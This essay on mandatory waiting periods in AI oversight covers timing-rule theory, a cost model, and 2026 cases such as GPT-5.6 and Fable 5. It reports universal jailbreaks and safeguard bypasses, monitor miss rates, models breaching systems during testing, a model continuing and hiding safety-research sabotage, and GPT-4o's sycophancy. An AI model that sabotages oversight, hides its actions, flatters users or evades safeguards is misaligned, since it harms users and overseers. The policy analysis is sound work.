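# Mandatory waiting periods between proposal and approval in AI oversight

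## What a waiting period is and how it could help

A mandatory waiting period is a rule that sets a minimum time between a proposal and its approval, or between approval and the day the decision takes effect. Governments impose such periods on handgun purchases, abortions, some loans and some constitutional changes. In AI oversight, the rule would apply to decisions to release a new system or change one that people already use. Waiting can lead to a better decision, but nobody may use the extra time, and the delay still costs money and postpones any benefits of the system.

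Suppose that on Monday morning a team at an AI company proposes to replace the frontier model behind its chatbot with a new one. Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. If the company has no timing rule, its safety lead can approve the change at lunch and users can have the new model by evening. Under a ten-day waiting period, the safety lead can't approve it until Thursday of the following week. The company could also place the ten days after approval, so that the safety lead approves the change on Monday and the model launches on that same Thursday. Someone who finds a problem on day six would then have to get the approval reversed, which is probably harder than getting it withheld.

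Texas puts its wait after approval. The University of Houston System's *Effective Dates* explains that a new act there cannot take effect until 90 days after the legislative session ends, unless two-thirds of the members of both chambers vote for it on the record. The two-thirds vote is an emergency exception, a stated way to shorten or skip the wait. Every session, some bills that their drafters meant to take effect immediately miss that vote and have to wait the 90 days. For the chatbot team, the exception might be a documented urgent fix, such as a patch for a security hole.

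### Neighboring rules

A waiting period is a minimum time before approval, and people often confuse it with a review deadline, which is the maximum time a reviewer has to answer. If the company gave its safety lead ten days to respond, the lead could still approve the proposal on the first day. Such a deadline protects the proposer from a slow reviewer, but it doesn't protect everyone else from a hasty one, as a waiting period would. A company can have both, for example by barring approval before day ten and requiring an answer by day thirty. Some deadlines, including those in several laws, come with deemed approval, which means that a proposal is approved automatically if the reviewer hasn't answered in time. A proposal can then pass because the reviewer was overworked rather than satisfied. The reviewer may also be outside the company. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and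 Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models, and it matters a good deal whether the time stated for the US review window of 2026 is a minimum or a maximum.

A cooling-off right lets a person cancel a decision within a set time after making it. If a business signs up for the new model on Monday and has a week to cancel, it has a contract from Monday onward, and the contract stands if the business forgets about it. Under a waiting period, a business that forgot would not have a contract yet.

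In a staged release, the company gives the new version to a small group first, perhaps one percent of users, and widens access in steps. Most users wait, but the new version is in real use from the first day. Staged release usually relies on rollback, which means returning a system to its previous version when something goes wrong. Unlike a waiting period, which ends automatically, an open-ended pause lasts until somebody decides to start again.

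### Five ways a wait could improve a decision

The general theory of such rules comes mostly from legal scholars writing about legislatures. In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, Gersen and Posner (2007) observe that the date of a law can matter as much as its content, because it determines when the costs and benefits arrive and therefore who gets them. They argue that timing rules do, and should, serve two purposes. One is to reduce agency problems, which arise when people who act on behalf of others have interests of their own. The other is to mitigate "deliberative pathologies", the ways in which a group's reasoning goes wrong. The chatbot team could suffer from both. Its members may earn their bonuses by launching this quarter while users are harmed by a flaw next year, and they may also be in a hurry. A delay might serve these two purposes in at least five ways, each of which depends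 on something happening during the wait.

The oldest argument for a waiting period is that passions cool. *The Risks of Deliberation* (Vermeule, 2014) describes a standing worry among the writers of constitutions that lawmakers will act hastily, out of passion or prejudice, and treats requiring a second opinion as a leading precaution. In the chatbot case, the passion might be alarm at a rival's launch over the weekend. The wait helps only if the alarm fades within ten days and someone then considers the question afresh, and neither is certain. If the company announces the launch date on Monday, its commitment will harden during the wait. If the pressure comes from a lasting race for customers, it will be just as strong on day ten, and much of the pressure on AI developers is lasting in this way.

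A waiting period can also give new information time to arrive. Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001), in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, treat adopting a law as an investment. Lawmakers cannot recover the cost if the law turns out badly, they are unsure of its benefits, and they can postpone it, though they lose its benefits in the meantime. They therefore hold something like a financial option, and acting now gives up the chance to act later with better knowledge. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* applies the same reasoning to regulators, and cautions that postponing a decision provides more information but never complete certainty. According to Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, later work by Parisi and coauthors found that delay is worthwhile to the extent that the costs are sunk, the situation is becoming clearer, the value of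 the rule is rising and its early benefits are small.

Those conditions distinguish fairly well between AI releases that have more and less to gain from a waiting period. A company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) cannot recall the copies, so it has more to gain from waiting than a company that keeps the model on its own servers. But waiting makes the situation clearer only if somebody investigates. During the ten days, testers have to try to make the new version misbehave, and the safety lead has to receive their results before the release is approved.

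Outsiders may know things that the team does not, or have interests that it ignores, and a wait gives them time to object. They need notice and a chance to examine the actual thing being proposed. Volokh's *A read-the-bill rule for Congress* describes the House's passage of an American climate bill in June 2009. On a Monday evening the House leadership replaced the committee's 1,000-page text with one of 1,200 pages. At 3 a.m. on Friday it added 300 pages of amendments, and the House passed the bill that day by 219 votes to 212, when no complete copy existed. After the 2010 elections the House adopted a rule that a bill must be available to members and the public for three days before a vote. A three-day wait for the climate bill would have achieved little if it had started on Monday, because the text was still changing. For the same reason, the chatbot team's clock should start when the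 version is final and restart if the team swaps in another, so that outside testers don't spend the wait on a model that won't be released.

Objectors also need someone who has to answer them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2009) notes that for most binding rules, US agencies must give notice, take comments and respond adequately to them. The paper uses 25 years of data to examine whether agencies release bad news on Fridays and holidays to avoid attention. It argues that timing rarely hides a decision, because so many groups watch the agencies, but that it can make monitoring and responding harder and influence which groups keep watch. A ten-day wait that starts on December 23 therefore gives objectors less usable time than one in March, and a proposer who picks the start date has some control over who objects.

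The fourth benefit is that affected people have time to prepare or leave, even if the decision doesn't change. A hospital whose software depends on the old model can test the new one, write workarounds or move to another supplier. To do this, it has to know what will change and when, and it can move only if another supplier is available. A wait after approval works better for this than a wait before it, because few people spend money preparing for something that may never happen.

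A longer wait can also reduce preparation. Fagan and Khan model a government that announces when it will introduce a protective measure, such as a sea wall, against a crisis that may strike at any time. Citizens then choose how much to invest in precautions that make the measure more effective. The later the announced date, the less they invest, because the crisis may well strike first and waste their effort. A government that takes this into account does best to choose an earlier date than it otherwise would. But an earlier date costs more and leaves less time to learn whether the wall is the right height or needed at all. Because the model concerns protective measures, its result applies more directly to a safety update than to an ordinary product launch.

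Lastly, a wait can weed out proposals with no lasting support if it comes with a confirmation requirement, a rule that a proposal lapses unless someone approves it again after the wait. *Second Opinions and Institutional Design* (Vermeule, 2011) proposes a similar norm for the US Supreme Court, under which two successive decisions are necessary to create binding law. If the chatbot team's proposal takes effect automatically after ten days, the launch goes ahead even if only one enthusiastic manager wanted it. With a confirmation requirement, the manager has to find support twice. The second approval must be a real decision, though, and it can easily turn into rubber-stamping, which is approval without an examination that could have led to a different answer. The magazine Governing describes how chambers in part-time legislatures sometimes pass the other chamber's bills because they lack the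 time or expertise to counter them.

Much longer delays may help in another way. *Make Me Democratic, But Not Yet* (Herz-Roiphe and Grewal, 2015) argues that legislators can be more disinterested when a constitutional amendment takes effect only after a substantial delay. Presumably few of them can tell whether the amendment will help or hurt them or their party by then. A single model version goes out of date too quickly for this to matter, but a company or a government could apply a similar delay to its standing rules for releases.

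### A simple model of the best wait

The second mechanism, new information, is the easiest to put into numbers. Let *T* be the length of the wait in days. The net value of waiting is then

V(T) = p·r·L·(1 − e^(−kT)) − c·T

Here *p* is the chance that the new version has a serious flaw, *r* is the chance that a flaw found in time changes the decision, and *L* is the loss that the changed decision avoids. The daily rate of discovery is *k*, and the expression in parentheses is the chance that reviewers have found an existing flaw by day *T*. This chance rises quickly at first and then levels off. If *k* is 0.1, reviewers have a 63 percent chance of finding the flaw within ten days and a 90 percent chance within twenty-three. The last term is the loss from delay, at *c* per day.

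Each extra day of waiting adds p·r·L·k·e^(−kT) in expected savings and subtracts *c*. The first quantity shrinks as the days pass and the second stays the same, so the best moment to stop is when they are equal, which gives

T* = (1/k)·ln(p·r·L·k/c)

If this is negative, the best wait is zero. At the start of the wait, the benefit per day is p·r·L·k, so waiting is justified only if p·r·L·k exceeds *c*.

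The following figures are invented. A proposal has a 5 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, and finding the flaw has a 50 percent chance of changing the decision. The avoidable loss is $2 billion, the discovery rate is 0.1 per day, and delay costs $1 million per day. Waiting is initially worth $5 million a day, five times its cost. The best wait is 10 × ln 5, or about 16 days, for a net gain of about $24 million. The table shows the results for other lengths, and for a case where finding a flaw changes the decision only one time in ten.

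| Length of wait | Net gain if r = 0.5 | Net gain if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $18.2 million | −$2.0 million |
| 16 days | $23.9 million | −$8.0 million |
| 30 days | $17.5 million | −$20.5 million |
| 60 days | −$10.1 million | −$50.0 million |

When *r* is 0.1, the best wait is zero. The testers in that column are as good at finding flaws as those in the other, but the company goes ahead nine times out of ten whatever they find. With this kind of rubber-stamping, a waiting period still causes losses from delay but brings little benefit. A longer wait makes the overall loss larger, so a regulator who suspects that a company ignores its reviewers gains nothing by giving them more time.

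The discovery rate has a less obvious effect. If testers work five times as fast (*k* = 0.5), the best wait falls to about six days and the gain rises to about $42 million. If they work five times as slowly (*k* = 0.02), the best wait is zero again, because each day turns up too little to justify the delay. With these figures, no discovery rate justifies a wait of more than about 18 days. Spending money on better testing therefore tends to help more than extending the wait.

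The same arithmetic helps explain why anyone would make a wait mandatory. Suppose the company would bear only a fifth of the $2 billion loss and the public would bear the rest. The company then has $400 million at stake, so its best wait is zero and it will launch on Monday, even though a 16-day wait would be better for the company and the public combined. This is the kind of agency problem Gersen and Posner have in mind. It is also a reason to doubt that the company will use an imposed wait well, because it will still have the same incentive to launch when the testers report.

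### What the model leaves out

Vermeule's *Optimizing Constitutionalism* sorts the objections to precautions in general into four groups. A precaution may be futile, it may put something else in jeopardy, it may perversely increase the risk it was meant to reduce, or it may be worse than a remedy after the event. The model captures futility through a low *r*, but it would need additions to capture the other three.

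If the company can roll back a bad version within hours and so undo four-fifths of the harm, waiting can save only the remaining $400 million, and the best wait is again zero if the other figures stay the same. Early release also helps because real users find flaws that testers miss. Parisi and colleagues extend their model to cases where acting immediately brings learning, and Fagan and Khan report that the literature on timing rules leans toward temporary or phased-in rules for much the same reason. A staged release, the software version of a phased-in rule, is a strong alternative to a waiting period when the harm is small at first and reversible, but a weak one when the first user can do irreparable damage or the company is publishing the model's weights.

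Delay can also endanger people who would have benefited from the new version. If *c* covers only the company's lost revenue, it leaves out the patient who would have had a better answer from the new model and users exposed to a defect that the new version repairs. With the invented figures, a total cost of $5 million a day is enough to reduce the best wait to zero. Delaying a safety fix can easily cost more than that, which is the main argument for an emergency exception. A weakness of the exception is that a proposer in a hurry will be inclined to call a launch urgent.

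Whether a waiting period backfires depends on how people behave when they know a wait is coming. The model holds *p*, *r* and *k* fixed, but the team and its reviewers may work harder or less hard because of the rule. Vermeule's 2011 article describes a common defense of second legislative chambers, which is that they encourage the first chamber to take more care and also catch the mistakes it still makes. If engineers who expect ten days of scrutiny also take more care, the chance of a flaw falls and the rule is worth more than the formula implies. But engineers might instead take less care because they expect someone else to catch their errors. If the wait raises the chance of a serious flaw from 5 to 6 percent, the $24 million gain from 16 days drops by half, and at 7 percent it is gone.

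A waiting period prevents an early decision but doesn't require anyone to start reviewing. Gersen and O'Connell (2008) observe in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* that when an agency has limited resources, deadlines shift effort away from work that has none. A safety team with other deadlines may well leave a new model until the waiting period is nearly over.

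## The 2026 US review window for frontier models

In June 2026 the US government invited AI companies to let it examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with outside partners. No company has to wait and the government doesn't have to reach a verdict, so the arrangement is neither a waiting period nor a review deadline. But the government held up one company's model that month and forced another to withdraw two. These are probably the closest frontier AI has come to a trial of delayed release.

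### How 90 days became 30

Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, led to the order. It was so good at finding security holes in software that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, such as large technology companies and banks. In early May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

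The White House was meanwhile drafting an executive order. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, reports that the draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a new model and that some industry officials wanted 14. President Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but backed out hours before, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. Trump himself said that the United States was ahead of China and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). On June 2 he signed a version that allowed up to 30 days, Executive Order 14409.

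Neither account includes an estimate of how long a proper test takes. The number looks like a compromise between officials who wanted more time and companies that wanted less, which makes it a poor guide to how long a waiting period should be.

Section 3 is the operative part of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which systems are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. Under a further clause, the section cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

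The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, and the public may get it much later. News reports often confused the two dates; DW, for example, described a process for sharing models 30 days before their public release. The order sets no minimum or maximum time between the partners getting a model and its public release. A developer could give the government only two days with the model and still have taken part, and most of the delay before public release could come after the window had closed.

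A mandatory window would have had a weak legal basis. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and the order cites none. But a voluntary window does little to restrain a company that gains from a launch while others bear most of the risk, because the company can decline to take part or offer only a day or two. It will behave differently only if declining would hurt it, and by mid-June AI companies had reason to think it might.

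### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details. An official told Axios that the framework was complete by the deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, Axios reported that only participating companies would see it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers.

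Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed people who described it for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. By their account, it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. Officials from several offices share the review. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. At an August 4 briefing, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

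That last request makes sense because a review of an early version may miss problems in the version people will use, but it also limits what the review can change. A company that has nearly finished a model is unlikely to retrain it because of something a tester finds in week three. It is more likely to add a filter, and most of the changes that OpenAI and Anthropic have documented from the summer of 2026 are of that kind.

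The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This is hard to reconcile with the case for waiting, which is strongest for models that nobody can recall. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were also largely left out of the framework's preview, and that smaller labs have their own complaints about the secrecy.

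### GPT-5.6, from preview to release

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached this process before the framework existed. It is a family of three models, the most capable of which is Sol. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that by June 26 OpenAI had been previewing it to the government for about a month, and that chief executive Sam Altman held meetings at the White House in early June. Four private red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, also got access on June 3.

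Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of its next model to a small set of government-approved partners. The US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

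On Friday, June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Altman had told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). In public he called the limited preview bad news and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. The company objected that such a process keeps its best tools from users and from people defending computer networks. Altman himself thought extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but disliked having the government pick the customers, teiss reports.

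CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday, July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, and late that night the company announced one for Thursday, July 9. GPT-5.6 became available to everyone that Thursday, 13 days after the date Altman said OpenAI had planned for the launch.

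Almost none of this delay fell within the period the order describes. The government had already known about the model for roughly 30 days when the trusted partners received it, although being shown a model's capabilities is less than having the model to test. The extra 13 days came between the partners' access and the public release, a stage for which the order sets no length. "Release" is also a vague boundary here, since the head of one software company says in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* that he had been testing the model for months.

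Whether anyone gave permission is also in dispute. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, a White House official denied that the administration had given approval or clearance and said that "no such permission is required or granted". On this account, the company alone decides the timing and scope of a release, and all testing is voluntary. That accurately describes the order, but it is harder to reconcile with Axios' report that the government had approved each participant in the launch. If the official is right, OpenAI chose to wait, and the government only offered advice.

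### What changed between the two system cards

OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's risks and safeguards, at each stage. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on June 26 and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on July 9. Together they are the best public record of what happened during the wait.

| | June 26 card | July 9 card |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's judgment of the safeguards | Sufficient for the preview period | Sufficient for general availability |
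| Sol's cyber safeguards against those of earlier models | No figure in the summary | Block about ten times more potentially harmful activity |
| Cyber monitor recall, overall | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Cyber monitor recall, prompts | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Cyber monitor recall, answers | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Biology monitor recall, overall | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Outside tests of the safeguards | A general mention | Separate accounts of four private teams and the UK AI Security Institute |

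The tenfold figure compares Sol's safeguards with those of previous models, not with those of the June preview, so it doesn't measure what the 13 days added. In July OpenAI also described its approach as more conservative, said that the safeguards would hinder some harmless users, and let those users retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

The two cards barely differ on recall, the share of dangerous examples in a test set that the monitor catches. The cyber monitor became slightly better at catching dangerous prompts and slightly worse at catching dangerous answers. Overall, it still missed about one in five examples from a set that OpenAI had deliberately made difficult. A safeguard can block much more traffic without catching a larger share of the hard cases, for instance if the company widens the range of requests it blocks. The monitor is only one of several layers, but there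 is no sign in these numbers that the wait made it more accurate.

In the July card, OpenAI also tightened access for individual members of its program for vetted cyber defenders, who now have to turn on stronger account protection to keep using the most capable models. OpenAI also narrowed a claim in its section on cyber safety training. In June, the section described current models as better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. In July, it said only that they were better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on well-defended targets, so the claim no longer covers attacks on weaker targets.

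The most informative additions concern outside testing. The four private teams worked for more than a month, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the safeguards in several rounds. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, techniques that get around the safeguards for many different requests. Developing one often took only hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each technique, but it went ahead with the launch even though the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

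This case doesn't fit the simple model of waiting, in which a release either has a serious flaw or doesn't and testers gradually find out. Here the testers found serious flaws almost at once and expected to keep finding them. A longer wait would have led to more repairs, but the institute could probably still have broken the model. The main decision was how hard the model should be to break before it is released, and more time doesn't settle that. The institute also had advantages over real attackers, such as live feedback from the safeguards, so its quick successes overstate how easily an ordinary user could break the model.

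Altman said on launch day that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a collaborative back and forth with the administration. Nextgov's *OpenAI's advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI had changed the models themselves, including their weights, and that the company didn't respond to a request for more information. OpenAI may have changed the safeguards around the models instead. Sol's score for refusing severe biological requests is 0.943 in both cards, and its score on one test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in search results and other tools is 0.910 in both. This is only weak evidence that the model stayed the same, because OpenAI may have reprinted the June scores.

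### What the GPT-5.6 case can't settle

Whether the 13 days improved the release depends on what OpenAI would have done without them. The private teams had been working since June 3, more than three weeks before the preview. OpenAI says it keeps testing and repairing after launch, so it might have made the same repairs during the first two weeks of public use. In that case, the wait spared the public two weeks of weaker safeguards, a smaller benefit than stopping a bad release. Alternatively, CAISI may have found problems that OpenAI would otherwise have missed. Altman's praise for the government's technical abilities is some evidence of this, but he also had good reason to be polite to officials who would be reviewing his next model.

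A similar model launched that week without a preview would have helped to separate these possibilities, as would a dated list of findings showing who reported each one and what OpenAI did about it. Neither seems to exist in public, and CAISI's account may stay private. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, administration officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

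OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, doesn't supply the missing comparison either. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that the company began a phased release on September 3. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that this launch also involved a voluntary government review.

### Fable 5, withdrawn after release

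The government stepped in after Anthropic launched Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. The company released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On June 12, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic got roughly 90 minutes' notice, according to Quartz (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

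Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens the main model's inputs and outputs, to recognize the behavior in the report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after its withdrawal. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, the government acted after the company agreed to a set of security commitments. The commitments Anthropic lists include earlier government access to new models and their safeguards, and staff to work with government testers.

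The link between the finding and the change is much clearer here than with GPT-5.6, because outsiders reported a specific weakness and the company fixed it before the model returned. It is less clear whether the fix made users or the public better off. Anthropic found in tests that several older, weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in the report. If so, blocking the technique did little to limit attackers. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, and every customer had lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

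Anthropic has an interest in describing the weakness as minor. The Center for AI Safety points out that the company itself had thought the version without safeguards too dangerous for the public, so a version with easily bypassed safeguards could be dangerous too. There was no agreed way to settle the argument. According to a source in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), a common scale for the severity of such bypasses might have prevented the export controls. Anthropic has since proposed such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it.

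Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch and had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, but the report that led to the withdrawal reached officials only after the public release, within three days. A waiting period might have prevented the withdrawal if Amazon's researchers had had Fable 5 during the wait and somebody had been obliged to read their findings. Anthropic could then have trained the new classifier before any customer depended on the model. Who has access during the wait matters more here than how long it lasts. If only government testers had seen the model for a month, the same problem might have surfaced in July.

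Only one of the two models had a restricted preview, but the companies, safeguards and politics also differed, so comparing the models can't isolate the preview's effect. Quartz reports that OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as Mythos 5. Anthropic, however, was in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract at the time. The decisions also didn't match the seriousness of the published findings. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which the government had pulled. British testers had found several for GPT-5.6, which the government let through. The testers had unusually deep access to GPT-5.6 and OpenAI patched what they reported, so the findings aren't strictly comparable. Still, they give little reason to think that officials were applying one standard to both models.

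The withdrawal also made the voluntary review less voluntary for other companies. On the day of OpenAI's limited launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had in effect created an involuntary licensing regime. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion later that summer, reasoning that OpenAI must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic. This seems right as a description of the incentives, although the White House denies it and the order disclaims it. But such a system is seriously flawed as a waiting rule because the wait has no fixed length. Companies can't plan around it, and officials can extend it for a company they dislike.

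### The pressure to release quickly

Trump rejected the May draft on the grounds that it would help China, which is also the most common argument against any mandatory wait. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, warned in June that limits on release and export could slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals the lead in developing and selling competing models. A release delay doesn't stop a company from training its next model, so it affects development only indirectly, through lost revenue and user feedback. Its effect on foreign sales is more direct. A business in Frankfurt that lost Fable 5 on a Friday evening has a reason to want a supplier that Washington can't switch off. But that damage comes from a sudden ban with no end date, and a wait that every customer knows about in advance should do less of it.

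A waiting period that applied equally to all American companies would leave their competitive positions relative to each other roughly unchanged, while a voluntary one puts any company that waits at a disadvantage. Anthropic made a similar point on June 4, when it wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic would not pause alone because that might let the least cautious developers catch up.

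Signs of haste appeared well before 2026. In late March 2025, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report that was supposed to come with it, and critics told Nolan and Kahn (2025) that this broke promises made to the US government and at an international summit. The missing report is evidence of pressure on safety paperwork, but it doesn't show how many days the testers had, since a company can test thoroughly and publish late. The four private teams that attacked GPT-5.6 had more than a month, which suggests that testing of strong models isn't always rushed.

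The pace of releases since then makes a fixed wait harder to fit in. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 56 days after the general release of GPT-5.6, so a 30-day wait would take up more than half the gap between its flagships. The wait would be harder still to fit in for a company that also updates its smaller models often. If it launched a model every 12 days and each spent 30 days in review, that company alone would have two or three models waiting at any time.

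A 30-day wait would still be possible, because reviews can overlap and the company could keep releasing a model every 12 days, each a month later than it otherwise would. But a CAISI team that had to examine two or three of the company's models at once, along with those of its rivals, would give each one less attention, and the daily chance of finding a flaw would fall. Companies might also respond by launching fewer, larger updates, which are harder to review. A rule could reduce the load by covering only models that clearly exceed their predecessors, but somebody would then have to test every model enough to tell which ones qualify.

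*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the research organization GovAI, compared EU and UK release dates with US dates for 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the European Union and 7 percent in the United Kingdom. The study tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, above all to data protection law. Nine had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

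European users have therefore received most models at the same time as Americans. One of the most prominent delays affected only the chat version of Claude 3 Opus, then the top-ranked model. It reached the EU 71 days late, but software developers there could build on the model from the first day. Delays have also become rarer, with none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. The study suggests that American national security measures may now be the greater obstacle to European access. According to Euronews (2026), co-author John Lidiard said that policymakers should take delays into account when they design AI rules.

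None of those European rules is a waiting period. They delayed a release when a company was unsure how to comply or chose not to. Clearer guidance may be one reason the delays declined, but a mandatory 30-day wait would delay every model it covered, however clear the rule became. The study also counts only delays, and a regulator would need to know whether Europeans were better off with the models that arrived late. Some of the 56 cases may be misclassified, because companies' reasons were inferred from public sources and a company that isn't ready to launch has an incentive to blame the regulator.

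### Use inside the company

The order ties its 30 days to the date when trusted partners outside the company receive a model. Nothing in the order prevents a developer from using the model internally as soon as it is trained. Staff can have it write code, run experiments and help build its successor while government testers are still examining it. A longer wait before release gives the company more time with the model almost to itself.

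This matters because some of the danger does not come from customers. Nolan (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that one of their models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. In the UK institute's tests of GPT-5.6, the model ran code on an outside service while attempting an impossible task and set off a security alert. The institute also tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if it were used as a researcher inside a lab. It found no confirmed case in ordinary tasks. When the testers put the model into a situation where sabotage had already begun, it actively continued the sabotage in about 1 percent of runs, and in most of those it hid this from the user. OpenAI published these results on July 9, the day of the general release, too late to inform any decision about earlier use inside the company.

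The unpublished framework may close part of the gap. According to Axios, it would limit employees' access to a model during the 30 days and log who used it, but it isn't clear whether "employees" means the company's staff or the government's reviewers. If it means the company's staff, a participating developer would give up a month of internal use, making the voluntary window considerably more burdensome than it looks. If it means only reviewers, internal use would be unaffected. The Fable 5 directive did restrict use inside the company. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) notes that the ban on foreign nationals applied to Anthropic's own employees, so their access depended on their nationality, regardless of what they were doing with the model.

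A waiting period could instead come before a model's first substantial internal use, with a second before release. Enforcing the first would be difficult, because outsiders notice when a product launches but not when an engineer gives a new model access to the company's code. In comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, the institute's Mackenzie Arnold has called for greater visibility into internal deployments, mandatory incident reporting, and the power to investigate serious incidents. Without measures like these, a regulator would have to take the company's word for when the wait began.

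## Changes to AI systems already in use

Outsiders notice when a company launches a model, but they can easily miss a change to one they already use. Changes are also more frequent than launches. In the year after it launched GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, about one every ten weeks. A company can also edit a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, at any time. In 2025, one change at OpenAI and two at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went wrong so publicly that both companies had to explain what had happened.

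### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started a rollback that took about 24 hours.

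OpenAI first blamed the failure on too much reliance on short-term feedback from users, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account from the same week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on May 2, describes the training and testing. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that score well. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

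OpenAI tests each combined model in four ways. It runs sets of test questions on subjects such as math, coding and chat. It also runs safety tests, and the ones that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, it gives the model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old version. Finally, its own experts talk to the model at length, which the company calls a "vibe check". In April the model did well on the test questions and in the A/B test. No test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

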